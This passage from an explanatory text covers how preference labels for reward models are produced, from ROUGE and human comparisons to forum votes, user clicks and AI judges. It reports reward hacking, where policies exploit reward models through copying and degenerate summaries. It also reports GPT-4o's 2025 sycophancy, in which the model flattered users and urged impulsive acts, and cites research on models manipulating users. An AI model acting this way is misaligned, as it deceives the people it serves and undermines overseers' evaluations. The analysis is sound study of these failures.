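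Searching harder for a high ROUGE score doesn't solve this. Xu and Lapata estimate that beam search could raise the ROUGE scores of 8 to 20 percent of greedy labels, but summarisers trained on the improved labels were not consistently better. Xu and Lapata had more success with graded labels, which credit a sentence for appearing in any of several high-scoring summaries. Graded labels allow for more than one good summary of an article, but those summaries are still chosen by ROUGE score.

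### The smart copiers

Asking people which summary is better avoids the need for a reference summary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Annotators working through Scale AI read a news article or a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of the two sources, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy against it. They continued collecting choices during training, so annotators judged new output as the policy changed.

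Annotators were instructed to choose a useful summary that accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and to mark down information that did not appear in the source. They were not told to mark down copying, and the trained models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news, though their design did not favour extraction.

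The table compares the news copier with four alternatives. A majority of three annotators decided each comparison. The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 articles.

| Source of the news summary | Average ROUGE | Preferred to the copier | Accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier (60,000 human choices) | 28.7 | – | 29 of 30 |
| Model trained to imitate references | 31.1 | 20% | 19 of 30 |
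| Imitation, then human choices | 31.6 | 26% | 20 of 30 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.6 | 60% | not checked |
| Human-written reference | – | 16% | not checked |

Of the four systems scored with ROUGE, the copier came last, but annotators ranked it second, behind the simple rule of taking the first three sentences. They had a good reason to prefer it to the imitation model, which paraphrased badly, often swapped names and was wrong in about a third of its summaries. Sentences copied whole from an article usually stay true. The human labels therefore reflected an important difference in accuracy that the ROUGE scores did not.

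Annotators preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written references for 84 percent of news articles and 96 percent of Reddit posts, which is harder to explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators checked mainly for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate, instead of judging the quality the researchers had in mind.

A human label can reward a shortcut in this way even if the annotator is honest. Checking a paraphrase means comparing every claim with the source, while recognising a copied sentence takes a moment. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so an annotator who looks for them will often judge accuracy correctly. But the stored label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the reward model learns to score copied text higher. The policy then copies more, and annotators see more copied summaries in the next round. Because labels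 had to come back quickly, Scale sometimes identified a careless annotator only after the reward model had trained on that person's choices.

The agreement figures fit this account but don't prove it. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one 61 percent of the time, two annotators 46 percent, and a researcher and an annotator 38 percent. (The paper's main text gives 46 percent for a researcher and an annotator, which is the appendix's figure for two annotators.) The annotators may agree more with one another than with the researchers because they share a criterion of their own, but with margins of two and five points, chance could also explain the difference.

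Later evidence partly supports the annotators' judgement of the news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own, more carefully trained annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. They examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which the annotator had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. This is probably because the references were highlights from news websites, written for people who had already seen the headline. Much of the apparent error was therefore in the references, and it affects every ROUGE score on that dataset.

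This defence doesn't apply to the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97 percent of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' annotators gave opening sentences poor ratings. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues removed posts with very short, very long or otherwise unsuitable summaries. Still, the reversal suggests that the way Ziegler and colleagues collected their labels contributed to their result.

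### A slower way to collect labels

Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the earlier group, no longer collected labels during training. They sent annotators a large batch of summaries, trained a new reward model on all the labels gathered so far, trained a policy, and then sent out another batch. This gave them time to find poor labels before training a model on them.

The researchers also changed the annotators' working conditions. New annotators completed paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Annotators earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, which removed one incentive to hurry. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each of the two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that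 a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10 and 20 percent of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and give feedback.

On a subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time (±4 points). An annotator's choice therefore predicted a researcher's about as well as another researcher's choice did. That subset contained only summaries from one imitation-trained model. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time.

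The researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, which is low for people who had designed the task together. Agreement rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they discussed, so some of the disagreement came from details that one person had noticed and another had missed, although discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the project usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs. Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and even low-confidence labels were worth keeping. Yeh and Li, by contrast, later obtained gains by removing suspect pairs from other datasets.

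### ROUGE and the reward model as predictors

Stiennon and colleagues used these labels to test how well different scores predicted an annotator's choice. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences in quality between models could not explain a score's accuracy. The table shows how often each predictor agreed with an annotator.

| Predictor | Reddit, imitation model | Reddit, model trained on human feedback | News, imitation model |
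|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57 percent of the time on the imitation model's summaries, but only 50 percent of the time, which is chance, on the better model's. Part of this drop reflects harder comparisons, because agreement between annotators also fell, to 60.4 percent with a margin of almost six points. But the reward model still retained more than half of its advantage over chance. On news, comparing the lengths of the two summaries predicted the annotator's choice better than ROUGE did.

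The reward model was trained only on Reddit summaries, yet on news summaries it agreed with annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. This weakens the objection that it merely memorised its annotators' tastes on familiar material. It also caught errors that word overlap barely detects. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most of the words in place, as in the deposit example, the reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time.

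The reward model also gave some credit for length itself. Annotators edited summaries to improve them, and other people then compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. (The appendix gives 76.2 and 66.0 percent.) When the edit lengthened the summary, the two rates were almost equal, at around 89 percent. The credit for length affected the policy, which wrote longer summaries than the references. Statistically correcting for length lowered people's preference for the larger model's summaries over the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent.

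A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually scored reference summaries higher when the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships and other personal problems, where that question is common, so the model had probably learned to associate it with good summaries. The larger reward model usually scored the unaltered summaries higher.

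### What optimisation did to each score

Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Paulus and colleagues that reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone can damage a summariser. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling to compare ROUGE with human-trained reward models. They drew $n$ summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, kept the highest-scoring one, and asked annotators to compare it with the reference. They repeated this for values of $n$ up to 2,048.

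Under ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a much lower level than under any of the three reward models tested. Selecting for similarity to a human summary therefore worked less well than selecting by a learned estimate of what annotators prefer, even though ROUGE uses the poster's own summary and a reward model sees only the post and the candidate. ROUGE also didn't reflect the gains from training on human feedback. On Reddit, models trained this way scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models, although people clearly preferred their summaries.

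The researchers then tested much stronger optimisation against a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to train policies against an earlier version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from about three-quarters as much data as the final one. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but annotators' preference for the summaries fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preference.

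The policy's output at a KL divergence of 250, the far end of this range, shows what the reward model overrated. For a post whose reference summary was about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with profanity and a plea for help. Summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a job search, followed almost the same template. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so the reward still depended partly on content. But the reward model was trained on comparisons between ordinary summaries, and nothing in that data showed that people would dislike this style.

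The project's final models, whose summaries people preferred to the references, were trained only to KL divergences of 18 and 14, well short of this point. Human comparisons were a better target than word overlap and allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Optimisation still had to stop at some point, but the reward model's score could not be used to tell when, because it kept rising. The researchers located the peak only by asking people again. Later experiments fitted curves to this rise and fall in quality.

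### Automatic metrics in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that ROUGE is a poor measure of the quality of individual summaries, and suggests that it gets worse as summarisers improve. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, written by people and by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The students usually rated the models' summaries higher. This undermines the assumption behind reference-based metrics such as ROUGE that a summary is better the more closely it resembles a human-written one.

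For individual summaries, these ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the automatic metrics. The correlation was generally higher on an older set of news summaries from systems built between 2017 and 2019. Part of the difference may be statistical, because average ratings of the newer summaries lay between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict. But developers now need labels in this same situation, since they usually compare two fluent responses from strong models.

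ROUGE scores also depend on which reference summary is used. *References Matter* scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same document, and the average ROUGE-L was below 30 out of 100 on all three datasets. On the news dataset, ROUGE-1 scores for human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average, more than the spread among the summarisation systems. When the experimenters repeatedly picked one reference per document at random and ranked the systems by ROUGE, the rankings often differed, except on a dataset of very short summaries. Using more references made the rankings more stable, but most datasets have only one per document.

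Other recent results are more favourable to ROUGE. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets and reported a Kendall's tau of 0.55 between ROUGE-L and human judgement on news. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. ROUGE did badly on long documents. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can credit paraphrase. Its tau was −0.46 on a set of government reports, so it tended to rank worse summaries higher.

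The tau of 0.55 and the near-zero correlations in *References Matter* probably differ because the two studies ranked different things. A metric can rank whole systems fairly well because averaging over many summaries cancels much of its error. *References Matter* found that correlations on the older news set were generally higher for systems than for single summaries. A preference label concerns only one pair, so its error isn't averaged out. Even if ROUGE ranks systems reasonably well, it may not label individual pairs reliably.

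Language models used as evaluators now do better than ROUGE in most of these comparisons. In *LLM-ReSum*, they significantly outperformed older metrics on linguistic quality, and one matched the human ranking on patent summaries exactly, while the best conventional metric reached a tau of 0.74. Because the paper proposes its own language-model evaluator, independent reviews are a useful check. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), which reviews work on describing computer code in plain language, also reports that human ratings align weakly with ROUGE and more closely with GPT-4. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that, in the comparisons it reviews, language-model evaluators correlate better with human judgments than older metrics do, but the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely between methods.

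## Labels taken from votes, edits and users' reactions

Forums and wikis hold millions of judgements that people made for their own reasons. A reader votes for an answer that helped, or an editor undoes a change that spoiled a page. Developers can turn these votes and edits into preference labels at almost no cost. Unlike word-overlap scores, such labels are based on people's reactions to a text. But nobody asked these people to compare two responses, so every dataset needs a rule for inferring a comparison from what they did.

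### Rules that turn traces into pairs

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score:

$$s = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

Here $u$ is the number of upvotes, and $a$ is 1 for the accepted answer and 0 for the others. An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. For each question, the Anthropic researchers drew two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

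The logarithm and the rounding stop a small lead from producing a label. Answers with 5 to 10 votes get 3 points and those with 11 to 21 get 4, so a lead of 10 votes to 5 produces no label unless one of the answers was accepted. Acceptance adds a point, about as much as doubling the votes, which gives extra weight to the judgment of the asker, who had the problem and could try the solution.

Askell and colleagues used simpler rules for two other archives. On Reddit, they paired comment threads that were identical except for the final comment, and labelled the thread whose final comment had more upvotes as preferred. On Wikipedia, they looked for edits that the editor had described in a note as reverting suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored text as preferred over the vandalised text. The three archives yielded 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit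 and 1.4 million from Wikipedia.

The Wikipedia pairs avoid most problems of popularity because both versions cover the same subject in nearly the same words and nobody votes on them. However, the rejected version is often vandalism, so a model can learn from these pairs to recognise a vandalised page without learning which of two good-faith drafts is better.

None of these rules accounts for when a comment appeared. An answer posted in the first few minutes can collect votes from everyone who reads the page later, while a better answer posted the next day is seen only by the few who arrive after that. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) corrects for this. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment in SHP is labelled as preferred only if it received more votes than the other and had not been visible for longer.

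In the rent example, summary B won the vote but had been posted three hours before summary A. Askell and colleagues' Reddit rule would label B the winner. SHP would leave the pair out, because B's lead might come entirely from being posted earlier. If A had received more votes despite being posted later, SHP would label A the winner.

Hugging Face's documentation page, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, contains an error that could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset from it. One line requires the winner to have been written "no later than" the loser, which reverses the rule. The summary at the top of the page contradicts that line, as does the data field that records how many seconds after the loser the winner was written.

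Under the timing rule, the first comment under a post can never win a pair and the last can never lose one, except when comments are posted in the same second. An excellent first answer that no later comment outscores therefore contributes no labels. The rule also makes traits common in late comments, such as borrowing from earlier answers, more common among the winners.

| Source of labels | What wins | What the rule removes | What remains |
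|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, Askell and colleagues | Answer with the higher rounded score | Small leads in votes | Head starts, visible scores, the site's audience |
| Reddit, Askell and colleagues | Final comment with more upvotes | Differences earlier in the thread | Head starts, visible scores, jokes, the forum's audience |
| Wikipedia, Askell and colleagues | Text restored after suspected vandalism | Popularity, differences of subject | Crude losing texts, one editor's judgement |
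| SHP | Later comment with more votes | The earlier comment's head start | Visible scores, jokes, the forum's audience, a tilt towards late comments |

### What a vote can mean

Votes on a public forum influence one another. Readers can see a comment's current score, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely, according to the Hugging Face page, which cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues. A comment with 40 votes may therefore have persuaded far fewer than 40 people on its merits. The page warns that a private vote with hidden scores might produce different winners.

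A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason. Readers may upvote an answer because it solved their problem, because they agree with it or because it made them laugh. Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit users favour jokes and informality suggests that humour matters. SHP's creators tried to limit the problem by choosing forums where readers value helpful replies and answers have some objective basis, so they preferred a forum like askscience to one like AskAmericans. They also left out comments by moderators and the post's author, as well as comments that nobody had upvoted.

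These filters don't check whether the voters were right. Most comments in SHP cite no source, so a confident but wrong comment can be labelled as the preferred one. The askhistorians forum is an exception, because its moderators expect citations. The voters are also an unusual group, since Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

Still, a model can learn patterns in the labels. The documentation reports that a reward model trained on all 18 forums picks the winner of an unseen pair 72 to 73 percent of the time, with accuracy between 65 and 80 percent on individual forums. It also warns that a model trained on one forum does badly on an unrelated one, such as when a model trained on cooking is tested on cars. Some of what the model learns may therefore be a forum's local customs rather than qualities that readers elsewhere would value.

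Vote counts can be used to drop weaker labels or give them less weight. In a test on the cooking forum, the creators trained only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. The model became more accurate on most of the test data despite training on fewer examples. *VPO* (2024) keeps pairs with close scores but uses the two vote totals to set a target probability that the first comment is better, so a win by 21 to 20 counts less than a win by 500 to 20. Both methods assume that a wide margin reflects a strong preference. But if early votes attract later ones, luck may contribute more to a wide margin than to a narrow one.

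*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) calls SHP and similar specialised datasets less useful for modelling preferences in general, but researchers still use SHP for narrower purposes. In March 2026, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used SHP data from forums on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, where posts tend to be clear questions with clear answers.

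### A reward model trained on upvotes alone

A reward model trained on votes can misjudge other kinds of answers even if the votes are fair labels for the answers people wrote. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) collected 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and trained a model of about 220 million parameters to score the answer with more upvotes higher. They trained it to produce a larger gap in score when the ratio between the two vote totals was larger.

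The model then scored several kinds of answer to new questions. It gave ChatGPT answers based on relevant search results lower scores than answers that people had written to *different* questions on related subjects.

The votes were fairly reliable, since annotators preferred the most upvoted answer to a question over the least upvoted one in 79 percent of 134 pairs. The problem came from gaps in the archive. Almost everyone who answers a question on Stack Exchange at least addresses it, so the model's training data had very few examples of an irrelevant answer losing. The data also contained little writing in ChatGPT's style. Annotators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the most upvoted human one 57 percent of the time, and a model could not learn that preference from votes among human answers.

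Rosset and colleagues filled these gaps with pairs constructed to illustrate one principle at a time. For relevance, the rejected answer was an answer to another question. For truthfulness, ChatGPT listed the claims in a good answer, corrupted some of them and wrote a believable but false answer from the result. The researchers tested the models on pairs of answers that language models had written to 500 difficult research questions, and at least three annotators judged each pair.

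| Training data | Agreement with the annotators' majority |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Adding off-topic answers as losers | 34.2% |
| Adding ChatGPT answers, with and without search results | 56.5% |
| Adding answers with corrupted facts or irrelevant sources | 65.9% |
| Adding merged versions of the two most upvoted answers | 66.8% |

The annotators preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94 percent of the time. The model trained on upvotes agreed with their choices in only 28 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance, so it had systematically learned the wrong preference for these answers. It tended to rank an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, first.

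Adding pairs whose losing answer was off-topic didn't help here. Agreement rose above chance only once the training data included text written by a language model. Part of the later gain may come from exposure to ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT wrote both the added training answers and some of the test answers. But Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge each type of constructed pair, and removed a type if people chose the intended winner less than 70 percent of the time. The final model agreed with the annotators about as often as GPT-4 did (65.4 percent, with some ties), although GPT-4 could see all the answers to a question at once.

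### Where more forum data helps

Askell and colleagues had used votes more cautiously. They trained reward models first on the forum and Wikipedia pairs, then on a much smaller set of labels for the target task. The first stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters when there were only 500 pairs of task data, and helped less when there were 5,000.

Askell and colleagues found that the first stage worked better when they split each pair into two separate judgements, teaching the model to call the winner good and the loser bad, than when they trained it on the forum's ranking itself. The average gain was about 5 points with 500 pairs of task data and about 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained to rank answers as a forum does must partly unlearn that ranking when the next task orders things differently. An experiment with synthetic data fitted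 this explanation.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, studied the effect of making the forum stage much larger. It first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 percent, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. On choices by Chatbot Arena users, the scores were 62.8, 55.1 and 60.2 percent respectively. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone did almost exactly as well as pairs from the whole network.

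That last result seems to conflict with the warning that SHP models do badly on unfamiliar forums. This could be because the warning concerns an older and smaller type of model, or because Stack Exchange's boards, unlike Reddit's forums, share a format and a set of rules.

The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss, where lower is better, on tests unrelated to Stack Exchange.

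| Kind of test | What the model must do | Effect of more forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject polished responses with planted errors, or ones that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Prefer the correct response in mathematics, code, knowledge questions and instruction-following | No gain at 1.5 billion, mixed at 7 billion, consistent gains at 72 billion |
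| Subjective | Match Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

The adversarial results suggest that a reward model trained on votes can learn to notice an answer that misses the question, given enough pairs and a strong enough starting model. Rosset and colleagues saw their model fail at this, but it had about a seventh as many parameters as the smallest model here and came from an earlier generation, and the two projects used different tests.

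Wang and colleagues at Alibaba suspect that style is the main reason their model did not improve on subjective tests. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82 percent of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57 percent of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so its predictions depended less on length. That change would lower its score on a test set whose judges like long, heavily formatted answers.

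Adjusting statistically for length and formatting considerably changed the results on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 tests, and the largest model then outperformed the middle one on most of the subjective tests. But the adjustment hardly affected HelpSteer2, where the loss had also failed to improve, so style cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers leave the question open. A simpler possible explanation is that people who vote on technical answers and people who rate a chatbot want partly different things. If so, more votes from the first group would be of little help in predicting the second group's preferences. The project's name, short for "World Preference Modeling", suggests a broader range of preferences than votes from one network of question-and-answer sites are likely to contain.

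The forum data was more clearly useful as a first stage of training. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 comparisons, with and without the forum stage first. The forum stage raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 69.9 to 77.2 percent, but accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices rose only from 64.8 to 66.7 percent. When the second stage used a pool of about 800,000 comparisons instead, the gains shrank to 3.7 points on the mathematics test and 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena, and some other scores fell. Forum votes help most when a developer has few labels of another kind, and they improve a reward model's accuracy on correctness more than its accuracy on what users like.

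### When the model can influence the person who gives the label

Archived votes don't change in response to a model trained on them, but users of a chat application rate replies the model has just written. A reply can earn a thumbs-up by answering well or by making the user feel clever or confident, and training on these clicks rewards both. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the model being optimised can influence the people who rate it.

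The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the fuller of its two accounts, OpenAI explains that it trains such updates on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

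For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers can illustrate such a shift. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 6 and 9. If the primary signal carries 75 percent of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.75. At equal weights, with the same scores from each signal, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. Training starts to favor the flattering reply once the primary signal's share falls below 60 percent.

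In review, the update did generally well on OpenAI's standard test sets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update.

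The rollout ran from Thursday, 24 April, to the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

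In its later account, OpenAI gives an early assessment that each of the combined changes may have contributed to the sycophancy and that user feedback likely amplified it. Many retellings leave out this uncertainty and attribute the sycophancy only to training on thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more bluntly that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It also says that OpenAI routinely teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up clicks, so it is unclear how much was new in April.

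Neither account states how the signals were weighted or gives the result of training the same update without the thumbs data. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a widely used model became sycophantic while its users' reactions looked favourable, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused this.

OpenAI says that the A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win clicks will do well on a test that counts clicks, so the favourable result was not an independent check. The testers' unease was an independent check, because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles rather than by how it made them feel.

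A thumbs-down may be more trustworthy than a thumbs-up. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it can follow a correct answer or a comforting one. For example, someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told the plan is brave will probably rate the answer before they learn how the plan turns out.

For that reason, OpenAI said in the days after the rollback that it intended to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try an early phase in which volunteers could comment on a new model.

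Long-term satisfaction would reflect users' regret after following bad advice. But it is still a proxy, and neither account explains how OpenAI would measure it. Measuring it by continued use could reward a model for the wrong kind of attachment, because people return to a chatbot that always takes their side as well as to one that solves their problems. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of sycophantic behaviour.

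*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines a more serious problem than flattery, in which a model trained to please its users manipulates or deceives them. It also notes that, in one high-profile case from 2024, the public doesn't know whether the platform optimises for user feedback.

### Deciding which users' labels to trust

Despite these dangers, developers have good reason to want users' labels. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that people now ask chatbots about so many subjects that hired annotators often lack the knowledge to judge the answers. The person who asked usually knows the background and what they need the answer for. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators lacked this information and had to guess what customers wanted.

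Users don't have to answer carefully. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better, and someone in a hurry may click either one to get on with their work. The usual safeguards against careless answers don't work here, because a company can't insert questions with known answers into a conversation that the user controls, or ask the same person to judge the same pair again.

Cai and Li propose a way to spot careless users from their clicks alone. The company generates the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. A user who reads both responses should choose A more often than B, while one who clicks at random will choose each about equally often. For user $j$,

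$$P(\text{user } j \text{ chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which attentive people prefer A and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a user who chooses A 60 percent of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

The method depends on knowing $\mu$. A user who chooses A 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive where $\mu$ is 0.6, or barely attentive ($\eta_j = 0.2$) where everyone who pays attention prefers A. Cai and Li therefore assume for their main analysis that $\mu$ is known and equal for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. The expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all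 users. The company trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen threshold.

Judging one person also takes many clicks. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7 and the company keeps users who chose A in at least 14 of 20 comparisons. It would keep 61 percent of the fully attentive users and 6 percent of the random clickers. With 100 comparisons and a threshold of 60, those shares would be about 99 percent and 3 percent. An occasional chatbot user may never see 100 comparisons.

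Cai and Li report that filtering labels this way improved the trained models in their experiments. The gain should be largest where carelessness is the main problem. But the filter uses agreement with the majority as a sign of attention, so it can't distinguish a careful user with unusual needs, who has good reasons to prefer model B, from someone clicking at random. That user's knowledge of their own situation was the reason to collect labels from users. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account when tastes differ, which would help if each group is large enough to estimate its own $\mu$.

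The filter does not protect against flattery, because it uses only how often a user chose A. If model A is the more flattering one and most people enjoy that, the users who read every word and enjoy the flattery most will get the highest attentiveness scores. The experts who estimate $\mu$ could catch the problem only if they were less susceptible to flattery than the users, though resisting it is easier for them because they would be reading replies to someone else's questions.

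## Labels from AI judges

A developer can give a language model the prompt, both responses in full, and criteria for comparing them, whereas forum voters and chat users get no criteria. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

### From a judging prompt to a label

In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the judging prompt starts with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. The text and two candidate responses follow, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with a line such as "Preferred Response=", which is naturally continued with "1" or "2". The researchers take the probability that the model assigns to each number and rescale the two to sum to one. They can also ask the model to explain which response is better, then add its explanation to the prompt before asking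 for the number.

The judge compares every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the researchers average the results. Suppose a judge gives summary A of the rent post a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. It favoured whichever summary came first, and the average of 0.55 is almost a tie. Another judge might give A 0.97 and 0.93, for an average of 0.95. A dataset that stores only the winner would record "A chosen" in both cases.

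Lee and colleagues kept the averaged probability $p$ as a soft label. If $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, the loss on one pair is

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.55 therefore teaches the reward model a gap of 0.2 points, and a label of 0.95 teaches it a gap of 2.9 points.

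A judge can also grade one response at a time. Lee and colleagues asked for a grade from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for grade 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8 give a score of 7.1. They used these scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without training a reward model. A developer who wants preference pairs can compare the grades of two responses, as UltraFeedback did.

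The choice of model affected agreement with human labels more than the wording of the prompt did. On summaries, a short question produced 76.1 percent agreement, and detailed instructions with a request for an explanation produced 78.0 percent. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8 percent. With the best prompt, agreement was 78.0 percent for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, 73.8 percent for a smaller one and 62.7 percent for the smallest.

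### Judges that apply written principles

An AI judge that is asked only which response is better must rely on whatever standard it learned in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced an alternative in which people write a short list of principles and a model applies them. The researchers used no human labels about harm, but according to Lee and colleagues, the reward model still learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

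For the rent post, a developer might replace "Which summary is better?" with "Choose the summary that makes only claims the post supports." A judge that applies this principle correctly will reject summary B, regardless of length, because the post doesn't support the words "for good".

The people who wrote the principle have endorsed a general rule without endorsing the label a judge derives from it. Someone might approve of "avoid needless alarm" and still object when a judge uses it to favour an answer that omits a drug's rare but serious side effect. Human annotators also follow rules that other people wrote, but they can object when they see a rule produce an absurd result, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors could in their shared chat room. An automated pipeline stores the label unless someone has built in a way to flag it.

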